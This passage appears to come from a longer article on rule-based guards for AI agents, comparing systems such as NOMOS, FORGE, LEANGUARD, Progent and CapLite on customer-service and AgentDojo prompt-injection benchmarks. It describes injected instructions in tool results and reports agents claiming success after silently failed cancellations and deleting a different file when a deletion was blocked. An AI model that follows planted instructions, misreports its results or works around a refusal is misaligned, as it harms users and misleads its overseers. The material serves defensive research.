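Replaying past conversations finds only glaring mistakes in rules. NOMOS flags a rule that would refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. It didn't flag the rule it made from "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", although that rule also refused cabin upgrades that another clause allows.

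An author can prevent some mistakes by writing more precise prose. AWS recommends stating time limits, thresholds, whose actions count, and whether a failed attempt counts. In the unapproved deletion example, the rule "no deletions without a manager's approval" leaves a translator to guess how long the approval lasts, whether it covers one table or several, and whether a failed deletion uses it up.

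### Refusals that help an agent finish

Even correct rules might be expected to lower an agent's success rate, since they take options away. On customer-service tasks they often raise it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, explain why. In τ²-bench's airline domain, the cancellation tool cancels a booking even when the policy forbids it. The agent sees no error and may report success, but the database is wrong and the task fails. Silent failures like this made up 78% of those they observed with GPT-4o-mini. They wrote four checks by hand, one of which compares each cancellation with the rules on fares, timing and insurance. When a check refuses a call, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can tell the customer or try something else.

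*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses policies written in Lean. A model drafted 45 rules from the benchmark's text, and people corrected them. The researchers proved that the program evaluating the rules follows the policy language's definition, but the proof doesn't cover the drafting. For FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the benchmark's policies into Datalog.

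| Rules | Agent's model | Domain | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three frontier models | Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three frontier models | Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
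| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | Retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | Airline, retail, telecom | 72.7% | 70.9% |

The models and set-ups differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. Neither of Yu and colleagues' differences is statistically significant, although their airline agent became significantly more consistent over two to four attempts at the same task. The fall for the Qwen models isn't significant either, but those models made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids when they ran without rules, and none when they ran with them.

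FORGE's gains came mainly from tasks in which it refused something. On those tasks, success rose by 31.1 percentage points in the airline domain and 8.3 in retail. Retail tools already check many conditions and return an error if one fails, as Reddy and colleagues point out, so a second check adds little.

Individual rules also varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation check refused 161 calls, all of them correctly. Their baggage check refused 42, including 40 that the agent should have made. A bad rule like this one may not show up in an overall success rate, so each rule needs its own audit.

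Sankar and colleagues tested whether explaining a refusal has an effect beyond that of the refusal itself. They told some agents only that their call hadn't run, and told others which rule they had broken and gave them a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Agents given the rule and hint made 719 blocked calls, compared with 983 for the others, and later completed 9.1% of the refused actions properly, compared with 5.5%. The success rate with bare refusals was 68.9%, significantly lower than the 72.7% without a guard.

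Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. Of 252 calls refused because of a wrong argument, it found a permitted version for 88, usually one that sent a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search afterwards on recorded refusals, so they don't know how agents would have used the results.

Giving the agent a reason for a refusal doesn't always help. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent repeatedly ran into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

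### Why attacks are different

In customer service, the forbidden action is usually the one that makes the task fail, and a permitted way to finish often exists. Under the threat of injection, a legitimate action can look exactly like the attack. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each part of AgentDojo, compiled it and got these results:

| AgentDojo tasks | Attack success without rules | Attack success with rules | Harmless tasks completed without rules | Harmless tasks completed with rules |
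|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The main rule lets the agent act only on people, links and accounts that the user named. Bank customers usually name the payee or have paid them before, which the banking rule also accepts. But a Slack user might ask for a summary of the article Bob posted, and the agent has to read the channel to find the link. The rule treats Bob's link the same as an attacker's, and no hint can help the agent finish. FORGE shows the same contrast, and its provenance policy also kept agents from completing many harmless AgentDojo tasks.

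A refusal can also lead an agent to take a different harmful action. In one of Yu and colleagues' attacked runs, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, but the rules blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which the rules allowed because the user's request contained a numbered list and therefore the number 1.

### A policy for each task

Progent, Sapien and Conseca use a language model to write a separate policy for each task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), who present Conseca in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that agents will meet more situations than anyone can encode in advance, and that security has to adapt to the context. Palumbo and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the generated policy matches what the user wanted, and leave policy generation out of FORGE.

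The user's request may also lack the facts a policy needs. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same model as their own system, NOMOS. Progent reduced attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 remaining attacks involved requests to pay a bill, such as one to pay it "like last month". The request didn't include the payee's account number, so a policy based on the request couldn't restrict which account was paid. NOMOS stopped those attacks because its rule came from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to payees whom the user named or had dealt with before. The rule also refused a legitimate payment to an account number that appeared only on the bill.

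Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, don't let a model write the policy at all. Their system, published in November, builds it from the tools' own descriptions:

1. **Classify the tools.** Fixed rules look at the first verbs in a tool's name and description. `get` or `search` indicates a tool that only reads, while `send` or `delete` indicates one that changes something. CapLite refuses any tool whose verbs aren't on its lists.
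2. **Find the sensitive arguments.** For tools that change something, these include recipients, amounts and file identifiers, but not message text or dates.
3. **Plan.** A model that has seen only the user's request and the tools' documentation lists the changes to make. It can leave blanks for details to look up. Nothing can add a change after this point.
4. **Read.** The agent looks up information with tools that only read.
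5. **Fill and check.** A model chooses values for the blanks from what the agent has read. Before each change, ordinary code checks that every sensitive argument exactly matches something in the user's request. If a value is missing, CapLite asks the user.

For the injected email (case 1), the planted instruction arrives in step 4, too late to add an email, and the attacker's address would fail the check in step 5. For the mistaken email (case 2), CapLite would ask the user to confirm the address if the user gave only a name. But it doesn't restrict the message text, so confidential data could still go to a recipient the user named. CapLite would also let a user delete a production table without a manager's approval (case 3).

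Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. In each test, one model did all the work, including writing policies for Progent and programs for CaMeL:

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
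| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.0% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

None of the 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded, but this required the planner to decide on all its changes before reading. When it could add changes afterward, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, because an injection could make the planner add a new action that used only values from the user's own request.

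The policies that the models wrote for Progent were both too permissive and too strict. They let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, and blocked 25% to 77% of the changes that agents attempted under attack. Larger models didn't write safer policies, but the largest one tested had only 35 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to frontier models.

With CapLite, agents completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as they did without a defence. In 43% of the failures, the planner had left out a change that the task needed. Confirmation requests, which the test counted as failures, accounted for 8% to 12%. Agents would complete even fewer tasks at a company with unusually named tools, though someone could correct this by adding verbs to the lists.

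### Keeping a policy working

As rules accumulate, those written by different teams can conflict. If a compliance rule forbids an action that an operations rule permits, Cedar blocks the action, whether or not the compliance team was right. Cedar's analysis or a log-only trial on AWS's gateway can at least reveal the conflict before enforcement begins.

A rule can also stop working when a tool changes, even if nobody edits the rule. One of NOMOS's AgentDojo rules tested an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was `recipients`, so the rule never blocked anything. In the workspace tasks, five of the six links between rules and tools never took effect for this reason, and attacks succeeded about as often as with no rules. Yu and colleagues fixed this by comparing argument names before deployment. A software update that renames an argument could break a working rule, so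 the comparison has to run again after each update. Mondl and colleagues' schema makes this check for Cedar, and a rule that no longer fits the requests fails to load.

People get tired of strict rules. NOMOS uses up a customer's confirmation on each attempt, so when a booking failed because of a formatting error, the agent needed a new "yes" to retry. This is safe, but someone who has to confirm everything will probably stop reading the details. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch protection off entirely if policies are too narrow.

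SELinux is a system of access rules for Linux that the US National Security Agency released in 2000. Fedora, a version of Linux, first included it in 2004 with a strict policy for the whole system, but left it off by default because it interfered with too many ordinary programs. Fedora's next release, later that year, turned on a narrower policy that restricted a few network services and left most other programs unrestricted. A company could likewise start with a narrow policy for its agents, covering payments, deletions and outside email.
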